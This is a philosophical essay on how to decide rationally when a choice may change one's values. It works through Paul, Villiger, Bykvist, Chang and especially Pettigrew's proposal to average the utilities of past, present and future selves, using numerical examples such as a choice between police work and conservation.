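In *Rational transformative decision-making*, Villiger (2023) accepts that swamping is always possible but thinks a person can sometimes know whether the swamping value would be positive or negative. Suppose she wants to emigrate. If the transformative things she wanted in the past, such as going to university, were good to live through, and emigrants' testimony suggests the same about emigrating, she can infer that the expected subjective value of emigrating is positive. She can then rationally emigrate as long as the rest of its value is at least as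 great as the total value of any alternative. If emigrating scores 6 without its subjective value and staying scores 6 in total, any positive expected subjective value makes emigrating better.

The method needs only the sign of the unknown value, so it requires much less evidence than a full calculation. But it can't settle the choice if emigrating scores 5 instead of 6, because she doesn't know whether the unknown value is more than 1. It also doesn't help someone who does not want the experience, and most people have few earlier transformations to learn from.

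A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, cited in Villiger's survey, is also evidence against the third premise. It found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. If imagination is good enough for ordinary choices, it may be good enough for transformative ones. However, a person could predict her feelings correctly without foreseeing what she will come to value. Imagination can also err consistently in one direction. Healthy people who imagine being seriously ill rate their well-being lower than people who are seriously ill rate theirs, which is a reason to listen to those who have had the experience.

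### Possibilities she has not thought of

Fine-graining requires a list of possible states. Steele and Stefánsson argue that someone facing a transformative experience may expect her awareness to grow, meaning she expects to learn of possible outcomes that are not yet on her list. On this view, Paul's problem is one case of a more general problem that decision theorists and economists discussed before her book appeared. An explorer or the first user of a new technology may also face it.

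The prospective parent could add an entry for "something I have not thought of". If she gives it probability 0.1 and utility c, and keeps her earlier figures for the rest, the expected utility of parenthood is 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1c, which exceeds 2 if c is above −11.5. But it is hard to see what evidence she could have about c, since she can't describe what the entry covers. Other parents can help by telling her how often parenthood surprised them and whether they welcomed the surprises. Someone among the first to do something has nobody to ask, and her best response may be to keep her options open.

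### Could a computer tell her?

Villiger argues that a program that had absorbed millions of people's testimony could not make up for a lack of evidence, even if it drew correct conclusions from whatever data exist. It would have no more access to a common scale of utility than a human adviser has. Predicting a person's preferences directly from what people choose, as streaming services do with films, would not help either. People facing a transformative choice don't know which option is best for them, so their choices don't reveal it.

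Villiger considers a proposed program that would predict which treatment a patient would want when she is unable to say. It would use her emails and social media posts as well as data on similar people. Applied to parenthood, it might use how often someone watches videos of babies. But we can infer nothing from this without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of them value parenthood more. Villiger sees a dilemma: predictions based on how other people valued parenthood aren't based on the person's own values, while predictions based on her own record aren't based on her values about parenthood, since she hasn't experienced it.

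The dilemma seems to prove less than Villiger wants. Every prediction about a new experience generalises from something else, and Pettigrew's reply to Paul, that facts about similar people can be evidence about her, applies again. A program that sorted people into more relevant groups would even reduce the difficulty Moss describes. Villiger's other point is stronger. Even if the program correctly predicted both the value of parenthood and how her values would change, she would still have to decide how much her present and later values should count, which no amount of data about people's values can settle.

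### Unknown weights and unknown values

If only weights change, these problems are smaller. Let w be Aneri's weight on conformity after police training, on the scale where her weights sum to 1. Her later utility for police work is 0.1 + 0.7w. If w is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.85, her utility will be either 0.555 or 0.695, with an average of 0.625. The average weight, 0.75, gives the same result in the formula. Because utility is a weighted sum, she needs only the expected value of each weight to find a job's expected utility, however uncertain the weights are. With ten features, she has nine numbers to estimate, since the weights sum to 1. Former applicants can help her estimate them even if they can't convey what police work is like.

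This shortcut assumes that she knows how the jobs score on each feature. Someone who has never tried Vegemite may know exactly how much she cares about taste but not how Vegemite scores on it. An applicant to the police may be unsure both how good the camaraderie will be (the score) and how much she will care about it (the weight). Suppose there is a 50% chance that the score and weight are both 0.2, and a 50% chance that they are both 0.8. The expected contribution to her utility is then (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, whereas multiplying the average score by the average weight gives only 0.25. She therefore needs to know whether the people who find good camaraderie in the police are also the ones who come to care about it.

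The experience might instead bring a value that Aneri can't yet grasp. We can write her present utility function as 0.55C + 0.45S + 0N, where N is the new value. This is correct whatever N is, so she learns nothing about N from it. To predict her later utilities, she would need to know both N's score for each option and its later weight. If N could be any function, her later utility function could also be any function.

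A prospective parent is somewhere in between. She knows that parents usually love their children, so she can list "having a child I love" as a feature, and other parents can give her some idea of how much it will matter to her. But she would come to value one particular child, whom nobody can describe to her beforehand. Other parents' testimony can help her predict how strong the new value will be, but it doesn't give her the reasons she will have for it.

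## Should present values, values about values or objective value decide?

Even if Aneri could predict an officer's weights perfectly, she would still have to decide which weights to use today. She could give one standpoint authority over the others, whether that is the values she has now, the values she would like to have, or the correct values, if there are any.

### Present values

Aneri's reasons for acting today come from what she cares about today. She knows that an officer would prefer the police job, but this gives her no reason to take it unless she already cares what the officer would think. By her present utilities, conservation scores 0.645 and the police job 0.485, so she should choose conservation. This answer doesn't require putting her two selves' utilities on a common scale, because it uses only her present ones.

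A post on the Oxford University Press blog tests the answer with a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when the buyer turns 80. The buyer loves Disney World now but expects to care little for it by then. If enjoyment is what he values now, he should decline the pass, as with Erik's theme-park trip, even though his present values seem to support paying a high price for it.

The more serious objection is parochialism, Pettigrew's worry that people would be stuck with the values they happen to have. Someone who grew up despising music, for example, would have to refuse a year among musicians if she expected it to change her mind.

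A defender can reply, as Moss did, that concern for later selves may itself be a present value. Suppose Aneri's utility for a life is (1 − r) times its value by her present weights plus r times its value by the weights she would have while living it. The police job has a utility of 0.485 + 0.175r. Conservation stays at 0.645, because taking it would not change her weights. She should therefore join the police if r is more than about 0.91. On Pettigrew's original figures, where the police job goes from 3 to 10 and conservation is worth 5, the threshold is only 2/7. If Aneri gives the officer's values any weight, she is adding utilities from two sets of values, so she again needs a common scale.

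The reply that present values can include concern for the future also applies only to people who have that concern. A young man who gives no weight to his life after sixty would be right, by his present values, to leave himself nothing to live on. If we think he is making a mistake, we must think that something besides his present values determines r.

### Values about values

Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all. He could joke with his friends and even enjoy it, but he would consider it a waste of time. Yet he would like to value frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending time with her would change him. He should stay away from Gail if he goes by his present values, but see more of her if he goes by his values about his values.

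A first-order utility function records how much a person values outcomes, leaving aside what values she has. A second-order utility function records how much she values having each first-order function. Pettigrew considers two ways of using second-order utilities to choose. Giang could do whatever gives him the values he most wants to have, or he could weight each first-order function by his second-order utility for having it and maximise the weighted sum.

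The weighted version has a technical problem, because it needs a zero for second-order utility that a person's preferences don't determine. Suppose Giang's weights on seriousness and frivolity are 1 and 0, Gail's are 0.8 and 0.2, and Giang's second-order utilities for these two sets of values are 0.3 and 0.7. The resulting weights are 0.86 and 0.14. A lecture scores 0.9 on seriousness and 0 on frivolity, while an evening with Gail scores 0.8 and 0.7, so the evening scores higher overall, by 0.786 to 0.774. But the zero of any utility scale is arbitrary, so we can add 1 to both second-order utilities without changing his second-order preferences. If we then rescale them to sum to 1, the lecture scores higher, by 0.798 to 0.789.

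Giang can avoid this problem by choosing the values he would most like to have, and Pettigrew accepts that this gives the right answer in Giang's case. But it gives no clear answer if second-order values change too. A footnote in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring, but he was happy and seems to have approved of having a boring parent's preferences, which he had previously wanted not to have. We could appeal to his third-order preferences about which second-order values to have, but those may also change, as may any above them, and few people have preferences at such levels anyway.

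Pettigrew also asks why second-order values should have priority. If Giang's two levels of values conflict, he could make them agree by changing his first-order values, but he could equally stop wishing to be like Gail. Someone who wishes they preferred Virginia Woolf to spy novels might decide that the wish is snobbery. Reflection can expose a real fault, such as circular preferences. But if a person's first-order values are already consistent, we need a further standard to say that reflection has improved them.

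I think Giang's wish should still count, because it shows he isn't fully committed to his present weights. But it is one more thing he cares about, and he can weigh it against the others without treating it as decisive.

### Objective value

Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, wanted for years to play in a band and now wants only to study physics. On the view he calls the One True Utility Solution, a person's utility for an outcome is her estimate of its objective utility. This estimate is an average over the utility functions that might be correct, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. On this view, Blandine has changed her mind about what is objectively valuable. Many parents talk this way when they say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family.

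If Aneri is unsure whether the correct weight on conformity is 0.3 or 0.9, her present weight of 0.55 means she gives the higher figure a probability of 5/12. As an officer with a weight of 0.8, she would give it 5/6. Her two selves then disagree about a fact, the correct weight, and one of them is further from the truth.

This makes it possible to apply the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs. It requires a person's present probabilities to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If I am equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident of rain tomorrow, I should be 65% confident now. For objectivists, the same applies to utilities:

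U(x) = p₁U₁(x) + … + pₙUₙ(x),

where pᵢ is the probability that the person will later have the utility function Uᵢ.

Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She thinks an army career is equally likely to have an objective utility of 9 or 1, so her own utility for it is 5, the same as for civilian life. By age 30, whether or not she enlists, she will be either 90% confident that the objective utility is 9 or 90% confident that it is 1. Her own utility for an army career will then be 8.2 or 1.8. These are equally likely and average 5, so she gets the same answer from her present utilities as from her expected later ones.

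Aneri violates the principle, because her weight is 0.55 now and she expects it to be 0.8 after police training. If she thinks the officer she would become will know better, she should adopt the weight of 0.8 today and join the police. But people can't usually predict which way evidence will move them, so Aneri's prediction suggests that the training would change her opinion without giving her evidence. Pettigrew compares this with taking magic mushrooms. Someone who knows the mushrooms will make her sure in ten minutes that she is floating in space has no reason to believe it now.

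Requiring people to defer only to later opinions they reach rationally is still too strong. Pettigrew's character Franklin now prefers giving to health charities and expects to prefer educational ones when he retires. He thinks both preferences, and the change between them, are reasonable. It doesn't follow that he should switch to education now.

How far he should defer depends on how reliable he thinks his later opinion is. Pettigrew illustrates this with a case from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people with the same evidence judge a series of claims. On each claim, nine of them agree and are right and one is wrong, but who is wrong changes unpredictably. Each person is therefore 90% confident in her own judgement. If she learns that a randomly chosen colleague disagrees with her, her confidence should drop to 50%, because one of them is wrong and it is equally likely to be either.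 If the colleague agrees, she can be certain she is right.

So an objectivist should treat her later opinions as evidence, update on whatever she can predict about them, and act on her present estimate. Pettigrew thinks this would be fair to her other selves, because they all want to find the truth and she has used what they know to look for it. It would not be fair if there were no truth to find, because an officer who simply had different values could complain that Aneri had studied them and then ignored them.

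Pettigrew objects that this solution needs too many objective facts. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the solution also needs a fact about whether physics is better than playing in a band, and by how much. If there is only one correct utility function, every such comparison has an exact answer.

The objectivist's best reply is to give up the single function and hold that objective value only limits which weights are reasonable. This can settle some choices. Conservation is better for Aneri at any weight on conformity below 0.75, so if only weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are reasonable, she should take it and the officer's preference is mistaken. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.85, both selves are reasonable and objective value doesn't decide between them. This version of objectivism is much more plausible, but it doesn't settle the cases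 where people most need help.

Objective value also doesn't cover attachments well. A mother who values her own child above all others need not think the child is objectively more valuable. An objectivist can say that every parent is right to value her own child most, but which child that is depends on what she chose, so that gives her no reason, beforehand, to have one child rather than another.

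### Choosing when no standpoint comes first

If none of these standpoints has authority, perhaps some choices are beyond the ordinary theory of rational choice. Ullmann-Margalit argued for this in the mid-1980s, in *Opting*, an early version of *Big Decisions*. She uses "opting" for a choice that changes the core of people's beliefs and desires, that they can't take back, and that they know to be of this kind. The option they reject also stays with them, as a standard by which they judge how their lives have gone. She distinguishes opting from converting, where people feel they have no alternative, and from drifting, where they make a series of small decisions without noticing where those decisions lead.

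We judge whether a person's action is rational by their beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls the person's rationality base. Opting replaces one base with another. She compares the change to a gestalt switch, like suddenly seeing a different figure in the same drawing. The person can't work out their new outlook from their old one because the way they assign value has changed. She concludes that such a choice can't be rational in the sense of being the best one, though it might still be reasonable.

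She suggests breaking the choice into smaller steps that a person can reverse. A couple might live together before marrying, and an academic might teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. This is sensible if the person mainly lacks information, but less helpful if the steps themselves change her values. If each month as a volunteer officer raised Aneri's weight on conformity by 0.05, her decision would depend on the length of the trial. After three months, her weight would be 0.7 and she would leave for conservation, but after five it would be 0.8 and she would stay.

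Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that are themselves transforming. Police training would be such an event. Chang doubts that these events pose a special problem for the idea that a rational choice depends on the value of the options. Her example of the second kind of choice is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her comfortable life to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. Making that decision may change who she is before she treats anyone there.

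Chang holds that committing to an option creates a new reason to choose it. Most theories of rational choice rule this out, because choosing to jump off a cliff doesn't give anyone a reason to jump. Chang replies that the power to create reasons has limits. One natural limit is that commitment can add reasons only when a person's other reasons don't settle the choice. If any weight on conformity from 0.4 to 0.85 is reasonable, Aneri could commit herself to either job and so give herself a reason to weight its strengths more heavily.

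Chang's theory explains how a person can take responsibility for her values instead of waiting to see what happens to them. It doesn't help someone who wants advice about which commitment to make. Chang might not regard this as a fault, since any reason that determined what Aneri should commit to would already have settled the choice.

### How each life feels to the person living it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, asks what a person should do for her own good when her preferences depend on what she does. His example is someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* explains that this could happen if marriage gives her perfectionist ideas that her own marriage doesn't live up to, while staying single leaves her with more modest ones.

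Bykvist argues that a person's feelings about a life count only if she has them while leading it, so we should ignore the married woman's opinion of single life and the single woman's opinion of marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by R. A. Briggs, who gives priority to a person's actual preferences over her merely possible ones, but not to present preferences over future ones.

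Pettigrew's character Cheragh has the same problem with a novel she has been planning for five years. The novel would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them and it would not meet the new ones. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Suppose her utilities are as follows, on a common scale:

| | Life with the novel | Life without it |
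|---|---|---|
| By her present standards | 7 | 5 |
| By the standards she would have after writing it | 4 | 5 |

Cheragh should write the book by her present values, which give writing it a utility of 7 and not writing it 5. On Bykvist's view she should not, because we compare the novelist's utility for having written it, 4, with the non-writer's utility for not having written it, 5. An objectivist who thinks that writing teaches people to recognise good fiction will also say she should not, since she should then adopt the higher standards now. If she wants to become a better judge of books, her second-order values favour writing it. On Chang's view, she may be able to commit herself to the book in a way that gives her a reason to have written it even if it disappoints her.

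I find Bykvist's verdict hard to accept. The novel looks worse to the later Cheragh partly because she has become a better reader, and his rule, as applied above, counts her disappointment as a drawback whether or not the improvement was worth having. The rule does avoid a contradiction, though. If Cheragh instead tried to avoid whatever she would later regret, she would have to reject both options.

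Expecting to be glad of a choice is no better a guide. Pettigrew's character Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child. She strongly prefers to wait, but if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she did not wait.

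The case is based on one by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, about a young woman deciding whether to become pregnant. Harman criticises the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". A mother's gladness can be entirely reasonable even if she chose badly, because it comes from her attachment to a child who exists only because of that choice. Deborah should clearly wait, even though she could correctly predict that she would not regret conceiving now.

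Each of the single-standpoint answers can explain why Deborah should wait. Her present values favour waiting, and nothing suggests that she wants to become someone who prefers the riskier choice. An objectivist can say that a mother doesn't learn, by loving her child, that it was better to conceive while ill. Bykvist's view can also avoid Harman's criticism, because it compares how good the two lives are for Deborah as she lives them, and she would presumably be at least as happy with a healthy child. But if her bond with the sick child made that life feel better to her, his rule would favour conceiving now. His theory covers only what is good for Deborah, so the child's interests would have to be considered separately.

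### Which weights have authority?

If Aneri's selves differ only in weights, each of these views amounts to a claim about which weights she should use:

| View | Weight on conformity | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Present values, without added concern for the officer | 0.55 | Conservation |
| Values about values | The weight she would most like to have | Police only if it is above 0.75 |
| Objective value | Her best estimate of the correct weight | Conservation, unless training would be good evidence |
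| Ullmann-Margalit | No weight has prior authority | Left open |
| Chang | A reasonable weight to which she commits herself | Either, if reasonable weights lie on both sides of 0.75 |
| Bykvist | 0.8 for life in the police, 0.55 for life in conservation | Police, by 0.66 to 0.645, if the scales match |

Some of these disagreements become less serious if utility functions differ only in the weights they give to shared utilities. Ullmann-Margalit's claim that a person can't work out her new outlook from her old one no longer applies, because Aneri's later utility function has the same parts as her present one. Aneri's only problem is then that two known sets of weights conflict. A value about values becomes a preference for certain weights, and an objectivist needs only a few correct weights, or ranges for them, rather than a separate fact about every pair of careers.

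The views can also agree in practice. For example, Aneri doesn't need to choose between her present values and objective value if both put the weight on conformity below 0.75. Bykvist's view is different because it uses a separate set of weights for each life, so it depends on how we match the selves' scales.

Cheragh's change of standards doesn't obviously fit this pattern. If she used to admire any competent novel and now admires only excellent ones, she has raised her threshold. We could call competence and excellence two shared utilities and say that she no longer gives competence any weight. Her earlier and later selves would then agree about what the novel achieves but disagree about whether writing a merely competent book is worth five years of her life.

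## Should the utilities of past, present and future selves be averaged?

If no single self has authority over the others, Aneri could treat her choice as one in which all her selves have a stake. Pettigrew proposes this and calls it the Aggregate Utility Solution. He thinks of a person as a group of her selves at different times, and says that when they disagree, she should choose by an average of their local utilities.

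### How the solution works

Aneri begins by listing the possible states of the world. Each state specifies what happens and also what her local utility function is at each time. She then gives every self in a state a share, a number from 0 to 1, so that the shares in each state sum to 1. ("Share" will always refer to selves here, and "weight" to features.) Her decision utility for an act a in state s is

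D(a, s) = α₁u₁(a, s) + … + αₙuₙ(a, s),

where uᵢ is the local utility function that self i has in that state and αᵢ is that self's share. All the local utilities must be on a common scale. Finally, she takes the expected value, using her present probabilities pₐ(s) for the states if she does a:

V(a) = the sum of pₐ(s) × D(a, s) over all states s.

She should choose the act with the highest V.

Suppose Aneri thinks there is a 70% chance that police training will raise her weight on conformity to 0.8 and a 30% chance that it will change nothing. If her present self's share is α, the police job has an expected decision utility of

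0.7 × [0.485α + 0.66(1 − α)] + 0.3 × 0.485 = 0.6075 − 0.1225α.

Conservation would leave her values alone, so its decision utility is 0.645. She should choose conservation whatever the shares.

Pettigrew does not average probabilities, because Aneri's present probabilities, if they are rational, already reflect what she knows about her other selves' opinions. The same is not true of her values, unless the objectivist is right.

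### Why average utilities?

Aneri could instead combine her selves' rankings, as an election combines voters' rankings. Kenneth Arrow set out three conditions for doing this. If every self prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must put them in the same order (weak Pareto). No single self may determine the combined ranking regardless of what the others prefer (no dictator). The order of two options in the combined ranking may depend only on how each self orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Arrow proved that no method satisfies all three conditions when there are at least three options and the selves can have any rankings.

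Pettigrew gives up independence, because rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Suppose one person's three selves rate a pair of careers 10 and 1, 4 and 5, and 7 and 3, while another person's selves rate them 5 and 4, 1 and 10, and 6 and 4. Both people's first and third selves prefer the first career and their second selves prefer the other, so a method that uses only rankings of these two careers must treat both people alike. But the average ratings are 7 and 3 for the first person and 4 and 6 for the second.

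The Borda count gives an option points for its position in each self's ranking. It uses the number of options between two careers as a rough sign of how strongly a self prefers one to the other. This can mislead, since the differences in utility between five ranked careers may be tiny or enormous.

Averaging satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions that apply to utilities. If every self prefers one option to another, that option has the higher average. No self dictates unless it has all the weight, and if the weights are fixed, an option's decision utility depends only on the selves' utilities for that option. Arrow did not use strengths of preference because he thought we could not compare them, so averaging avoids his theorem only if the selves' utilities are on a common scale.

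We could also average the selves' expected utilities, each calculated from that self's own utilities and probabilities. Pettigrew rejects this because of cases like this one. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura's utility is 3 for a biography and −5 for a drama, Noni's are the reverse, and both give staying at home 0. Each is 75% confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each gives going an expected utility of 1. If we average their expected utilities, they should go. But if we average their utilities first, they should stay at home, because going has an average utility of −1 whichever kind of film it is, and staying at home has 0.

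He thinks they should stay at home, because their agreement to go is superficial. Each wants to go only because she thinks the other is probably wrong about the film. He thinks we should combine people's reasons for a judgement before we combine the judgements. This violates weak Pareto, but it need not do so in Aneri's case. If we calculate every self's expected utilities with Aneri's present probabilities, and the shares are the same in every state, averaging before or after taking expectations gives the same result.

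### The dominance argument

Even if we combine the selves' utilities, we could use the median or the geometric mean instead of a weighted average. Pettigrew's argument for weighted averages starts from a principle of minimal mutilation, on which decision utilities should be no further from the selves' utilities than necessary. He measures the distance between two utility functions by squaring the difference between them for each outcome and taking the square root of the sum. If the decision utilities are not a weighted average of the selves' utilities, some weighted average is closer to every self's utilities. Replacing a weighted average with any other utilities, however, increases the distance from at least one self's utilities.

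Aneri's utilities for the police and conservation are (0.485, 0.645) now and (0.66, 0.62) later, as an officer. Decision utilities of (0.6, 0.7) are 0.127 from her present utilities and 0.1 from her later ones. A weighted average, with 0.4 on her present utilities and 0.6 on her later utilities, gives (0.59, 0.63), which is closer to both, at distances of 0.106 and 0.071.

To see why this always works, let b be a proposed list of decision utilities and c the weighted average closest to it. For any self's list a, the angle at c between a and b is at least a right angle, because otherwise we could get closer to b by moving from c towards a. It follows that |a − b|² is at least |a − c|² + |c − b|², so c is closer to a than b is. For the converse, suppose c = α₁a₁ + … + αₙaₙ. Then for any other list b,

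α₁|a₁ − b|² + … + αₙ|aₙ − b|² = α₁|a₁ − c|² + … + αₙ|aₙ − c|² + |c − b|²,

and b must be further than c from at least one self.

The argument depends on how we measure distance. Pettigrew derives his measure from five conditions, four of which are fairly mild. Under one of them, for example, an outcome on which two selves agree adds nothing to the distance between them. These four allow us to add up the differences without squaring them. The remaining condition rules that out by requiring that reversals of order increase distance, and that reversals of the same size increase it equally. Suppose one self rates two jobs 1 and 2, and another rates them 3 and 4. The differences add up to 4. If we swap the second self's ratings, they still add up to 4, although the selves now disagree about which job is better. The squared differences add up to 8 before the swap and 10 after it.

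Counting disagreement about order makes sense, but it is less clear why equal reversals must count equally. If we add up unsquared differences, decision utilities of 0.66 for the police and 0.645 for conservation pass the test, because no other pair of utilities is closer to those of both of Aneri's selves. These figures take each job's utility from the self who would be doing it, as Bykvist's rule does. They favour the police, but they are not a weighted average of the two selves' utilities.

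The principle of minimal mutilation also has a problem. The officer wants Aneri to join the police, and has no reason to care whether Aneri's decision utilities resemble the officer's. Decision utilities of 0.69 and 0.73 are further from both selves' utilities than 0.59 and 0.63, but lead to the same choice. Harsanyi's theorem provides a better argument. If the same selves count for every option, and Aneri never goes against a ranking of lotteries on which they all agree, her decision utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The selves can't be agreeing for the sort of reason that misled Maura and Noni, because the probabilities in a lottery are fixed.

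### An average of weights

If the selves share utilities v₁, …, vₖ, and self i gives vⱼ the weight wᵢⱼ, then averaging their utility functions gives vⱼ the weight

α₁w₁ⱼ + … + αₙwₙⱼ.

The decision weights are therefore averages of the selves' weights. With equal shares, Aneri's decision weights are 0.675 for conformity and 0.325 for self-direction, which could be her values halfway through police training. Her ranking reverses only when the weight on conformity reaches 0.75, so she should choose conservation.

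Averaging can also favour a job that neither self would put first. A job that scores 0.66 on conformity and 0.62 on self-direction has a utility of 0.642 for her present self, who slightly prefers conservation, and 0.652 for the officer, who slightly prefers the police. Its average utility is 0.647, which is higher than the average for either conservation or the police.

### Which selves count?

The officer will exist only if Aneri joins the police. If both selves count for both jobs, the police job is better when the officer's weighted preference for it, 0.04(1 − α), is greater than the present self's weighted preference for conservation, 0.16α. This is true when α is below 0.2.

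Pettigrew counts only the selves that a life contains. The police job's decision utility is then 0.66 − 0.175α, while conservation's is 0.645 regardless of the shares, because every self in that life has Aneri's present values. Aneri should join the police only if α is below about 0.086. With Pettigrew's original utilities for the two jobs, both thresholds are much higher.

| Aneri should join the police if her present self's share is below | Both selves count for both jobs | Only the selves in each life count |
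|---|---|---|
| Utilities used here | 0.2 | 0.086 |
| Pettigrew's utilities | 0.82 | 0.71 |

It seems odd to protect the officer's interests in a life that she is not part of. If merely possible selves count, Aneri's choice can also depend on an offer that none of her selves wants, and it should not. Suppose a security firm offers her a job that scores 0.5 on conformity and 0 on self-direction, and the training would leave her caring only about conformity. Her present self, the officer and the security guard would all rank this job last. But if all three have equal shares, her decision weight on conformity rises from 0.675 to 0.783, and she should join the police instead of going into conservation.

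Counting only the selves in each life causes a different problem. Suppose a second conservation post scores 0.61 and 0.71, slightly better than the first on both features, but would change her values just as police training would. Her present self rates the second post 0.655 and the first 0.645, and her later self rates them 0.63 and 0.62, so both prefer the second. With equal shares, though, the second post's decision utility is 0.6425 and the first's is 0.645. Under this rule, she should turn down a post that is better on both features and that she would prefer at every moment of either life. Her decision utility is also no longer a weighted sum of conformity and self-direction, because the weights depend on which post she takes.

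Pettigrew could reply that the second post would leave her worse off, because she would come to care more about the feature it offers less of. That is more relevant than a job offer nobody wants, so his version seems preferable. But his version requires the selves' utilities to have a common zero as well as a common unit, and it sometimes overrides a preference that all the selves share.

### What could the shares depend on?

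Giving every self an equal share usually favours future selves, because people choose careers when they are young. Suppose each year counts as a separate self, and Aneri would spend forty years in the police, with her values changing as soon as she joined. Her present self then has a share of 1/41, or 0.024, so she should join. Also counting the seven years before the choice, when she already had her present values, changes the result. Eight of the 48 selves then hold those values, with a combined share of 0.167, so she should choose conservation.

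The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for a person to decide partly by what he wanted ten years ago. But suppose Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If his past selves' values get no weight, it seems that he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values have probably not changed, and that he is tempted to act against them out of fear. Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and has a fatal car accident on the way home. She may send for a priest, because she now values what a priest can offer.

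The example of Blandine makes a better case for giving weight to past selves. She gave up time with her school friends to study and practise before she turned from music to physics. Pettigrew compares her younger selves with a grandmother who put aside her own interests to educate her granddaughter. Under his Beneficiary Principle, a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give those selves' preferences some weight, with a higher minimum for larger sacrifices.

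He does not count something as a sacrifice if the person hoped for repayment, since otherwise people could create obligations by doing favours. This makes the principle hard to apply to Blandine. If she worked to become a musician, her younger selves were investing, so the principle gives them no claim. If she worked to give herself a choice later, she already has what they wanted for her, and it is less clear why their hopes for a musical career should count as well.

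For future selves, Pettigrew draws on Derek Parfit's idea that a person may reasonably care less about selves with whom she shares fewer memories, beliefs and experiences. The risk of dying explains only a little of people's preference for having good things soon. Someone who valued chocolate equally at all times, and preferred one block today to two next week only because she might die first, would have to think she had at least a 50% chance of dying within the week. If Aneri makes each later year's share a tenth smaller than the previous year's, her present self has a share of about 0.10 in a forty-year police career. That is just enough to make conservation the better choice, even without counting her past selves.

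Pettigrew also suggests giving larger shares to selves whose values are close to the present self's, because otherwise people would have too much reason to adapt to bad circumstances. Suppose a woman can either campaign against oppression or do nothing and learn to approve of it. If she campaigns, her past, present and later selves will all give her life a utility of 5. If she does nothing, her past and present selves will give it 4 and her later self will give it k. With equal shares, she should learn to approve if k is more than 7. Giving her later self a smaller share raises that threshold. Pettigrew compares only utilities for outcomes that the decision could bring about, since disagreement about anything else does not affect the choice.

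Giving more weight to selves closer to the present one counts against changes for the better as much as changes for the worse. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri 2022) illustrates this with two cases. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness favours his present, charitable values. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will later prefer charity, so closeness favours the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better.

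### Who sets the shares?

Burri's main criticism is that the Aggregate Utility Solution can accommodate her suggestion but also many others. Since rationality requires only that the shares sum to 1, Fernando can justify either decision by choosing suitable shares. The solution does rule out some options. If both of Aneri's selves count for every job, she can't choose a job that isn't best for any weight on conformity between 0.55 and 0.8. To choose among the remaining jobs, she needs some other reason to prefer one set of shares to another. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, because she doubts that work in decision theory can do much better.

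Pettigrew accepts that there are few rational limits on the shares, and thinks the limits he does find are closer to moral ones. He argues that decision theorists should help people reflect on their utilities instead of always taking them as given, and he offers his considerations about shares for that purpose.

This makes his view hard to distinguish from the one it is meant to replace. If Aneri sets the shares by how much she now cares about her other selves, she is acting on her present values. The formula 0.485α + 0.66(1 − α) is the one we used earlier for a present self who cares about the officer, with α in place of 1 − r. The difference must be that she can be mistaken about the shares. She can misjudge how closely she is connected to a later self, or what an earlier one gave up for her, but she could also get all of those facts right and still not know how much they should count.

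A chooser's values about values might help set the weights. Giang, for example, could give more weight to a self who values frivolity as Gail does. In a 2021 review of Pettigrew's book, David Strohmaier suggests that such higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages they get there.

A present self with a small share may also refuse to be outvoted. If Aneri's share is 0.05, she has to join the police against her own preference, for the sake of someone with whom she may have little in common. Pettigrew thinks that equal shares could alienate people from their decisions in this way, which is one reason he does not require them. But he also describes a group of captives who take turns making decisions. Whoever is in charge ought to consider the others, because they have no power at that moment, and he notes that a person's selves are in a similar position. *Autonomy for Changing Selves*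 (Pettigrew 2021) describes an approach that treats selves like artisans who each make one part of the same clock.

The captives, however, exist regardless of what the person in charge decides, but the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police. The comparison gives Aneri a strong reason to consider the selves she will have whatever she chooses, and a weaker reason to create a self whose preferences she must then consider.

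### Do decision utilities depend on the description?

Maura and Noni's case raises a further difficulty, which Pettigrew credits to Matthias Hild. If we describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", each gives it a utility of 1, so the average is 1. If we specify what kind of film it is, the average is −1. Their decision should not depend on how much detail we include.

Pettigrew thinks his own solution has this problem. In his example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and his values will change as he learns more about her. Not adopting has a utility of 1. Adopting has a utility of 2 if he leaves Sophie's temperament out of the description, and 0 if he includes it. But the 0 depends on a one-third chance that he will become certain of her temperament and be wrong. If he learns rationally from evidence, he should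 expect to be certain only when he is right, and adopting then has a utility of 2 on both descriptions.

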